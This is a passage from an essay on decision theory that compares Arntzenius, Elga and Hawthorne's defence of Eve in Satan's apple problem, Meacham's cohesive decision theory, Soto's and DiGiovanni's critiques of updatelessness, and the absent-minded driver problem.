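Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the opposite view in 2004. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and Eve loses 10 if she takes infinitely many. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve has made no mistake if her present choice can't influence her later ones, and that she does badly because she can't bind herself to a plan.

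To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and wanting only what is best for her. Adviser 37 can't affect the other decisions, and so should recommend taking piece 37. The set-up is close to Psy-Kosh's, but Eve's problem has no best plan, because whatever finite number of pieces she takes, she could have taken one more. The driver and the ten people do have a best plan, and it is easy to find.

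Meacham rejects the general principle behind this defence, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Her doing well in that problem doesn't help an agent who can't. Meacham compares this defence to the excuse some theorists make for CDT, that its troubles vanish once the agent can randomise, and rejects both. Either excuse could be made in the case of the driver without a coin, since he would do better if he could bind himself to continue or had a suitable coin.

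Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* does better without requiring agents to bind themselves in advance, so a theory that does worse can't be excused by saying that no rule could. Under cohesive decision theory, an agent performs the act that belongs to the complete strategy with the highest expected utility by her initial beliefs. She needn't have made a plan or have the willpower to stick to one, because she can work out the strategy when she chooses. For the same reason, it doesn't matter if the driver forgets what he decided in the bar. The theory is very nearly UDT, though Meacham reached it independently and doesn't describe it in terms of algorithms.

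In a footnote, Meacham extends the idea to different people. A global strategy assigns a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent carries out their own part. Psy-Kosh's ten people could use this even if they had never met. The approach requires a prior that doesn't belong to any one of them, and Meacham acknowledges that it is hard to say which prior that is. Using one agent's first beliefs would be arbitrary. The beliefs one ought to have with no evidence seem better, but philosophers disagree about whether there is only one such set.

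This doubt hardly matters for the three problems. The driver's tree and the copies' tree contain no chance nodes, so the calculation uses no prior over worlds, and in Psy-Kosh's problem the prior is the stated probability of a coin flip. The doubt is more serious for UDT as a general theory. A UDT agent that faced the counterfactual mugging every day, always with the same digit of pi, would keep paying forever for the sake of a world it had long known to be impossible.

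Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no neat rule will tell an agent which information to ignore. Learning helps an agent act well, but it also lets others exploit the way the agent responds. In a game of chicken, a player who waits to see whether the other will swerve gives the other a reason to drive straight. A player can avoid this by committing to drive straight before thinking much about the opponent, but if both do so, they crash. Soto was thinking of bargaining between advanced AI systems, and thought they were unlikely to all settle on the same degree of updatelessness. The worry depends on opposed interests, so it does not apply to Alice, who loses nothing if the other deciders can predict her.

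In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni asks why the past should have any authority. The argument builds on the philosopher Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, which treats a person at different times as separate decision-makers. They mostly share values but have different evidence, and each should do what is best given their own evidence. An earlier self may restrict a later one by force or habit, but merely intending something doesn't oblige the later self to do it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

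DiGiovanni applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the traveller's mother, who cares about the traveller's survival as much as the traveller does, meets the traveller and the motorist in town, and the motorist, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, since the motorist has already rescued the traveller. On DiGiovanni's view, the traveller is in the same position. DiGiovanni allows that it may help to persuade oneself beforehand that updateless reasoning is correct, but suspects that people overestimate how binding their intentions are. People also appeal to earlier plans in cases where no earlier self existed to make them.

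*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that treats following the earlier plan as "cooperating with your past self" and not as part of decision theory. This suits the driver, who made his plan in the bar, but it suits the copies less well because they may never have discussed the game before they were copied.

In most of these cases, DiGiovanni's position doesn't conflict with the prior policy. A driver with a coin who reasons causally and uses thirding has no reason to deviate from p = 2/3. Alice has good reason to say "nay" if she expects the others to. Separate decision-makers can follow the prior policy because each finds it acceptable on their own evidence, even though they aren't obliged to.

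Suppose the driver has no coin. A causal driver who expects to continue at the other intersection will exit at this one, and so gets 0. Continuing would get him to the motel, and he can do it without binding himself in advance, as long as he chooses by the same calculation at both intersections. At the exit he knows everything about the road that he knew in the bar, wants the same thing, and can see that the reasoning he is about to act on will take him off at the first exit. One could still call each of his time-slices rational and blame his inability to bind himself, as Arntzenius and colleagues do with Eve. But Meacham's reply to the defenders of binding seems right here: a rule that does better with the same options is available, so the driver should use it.
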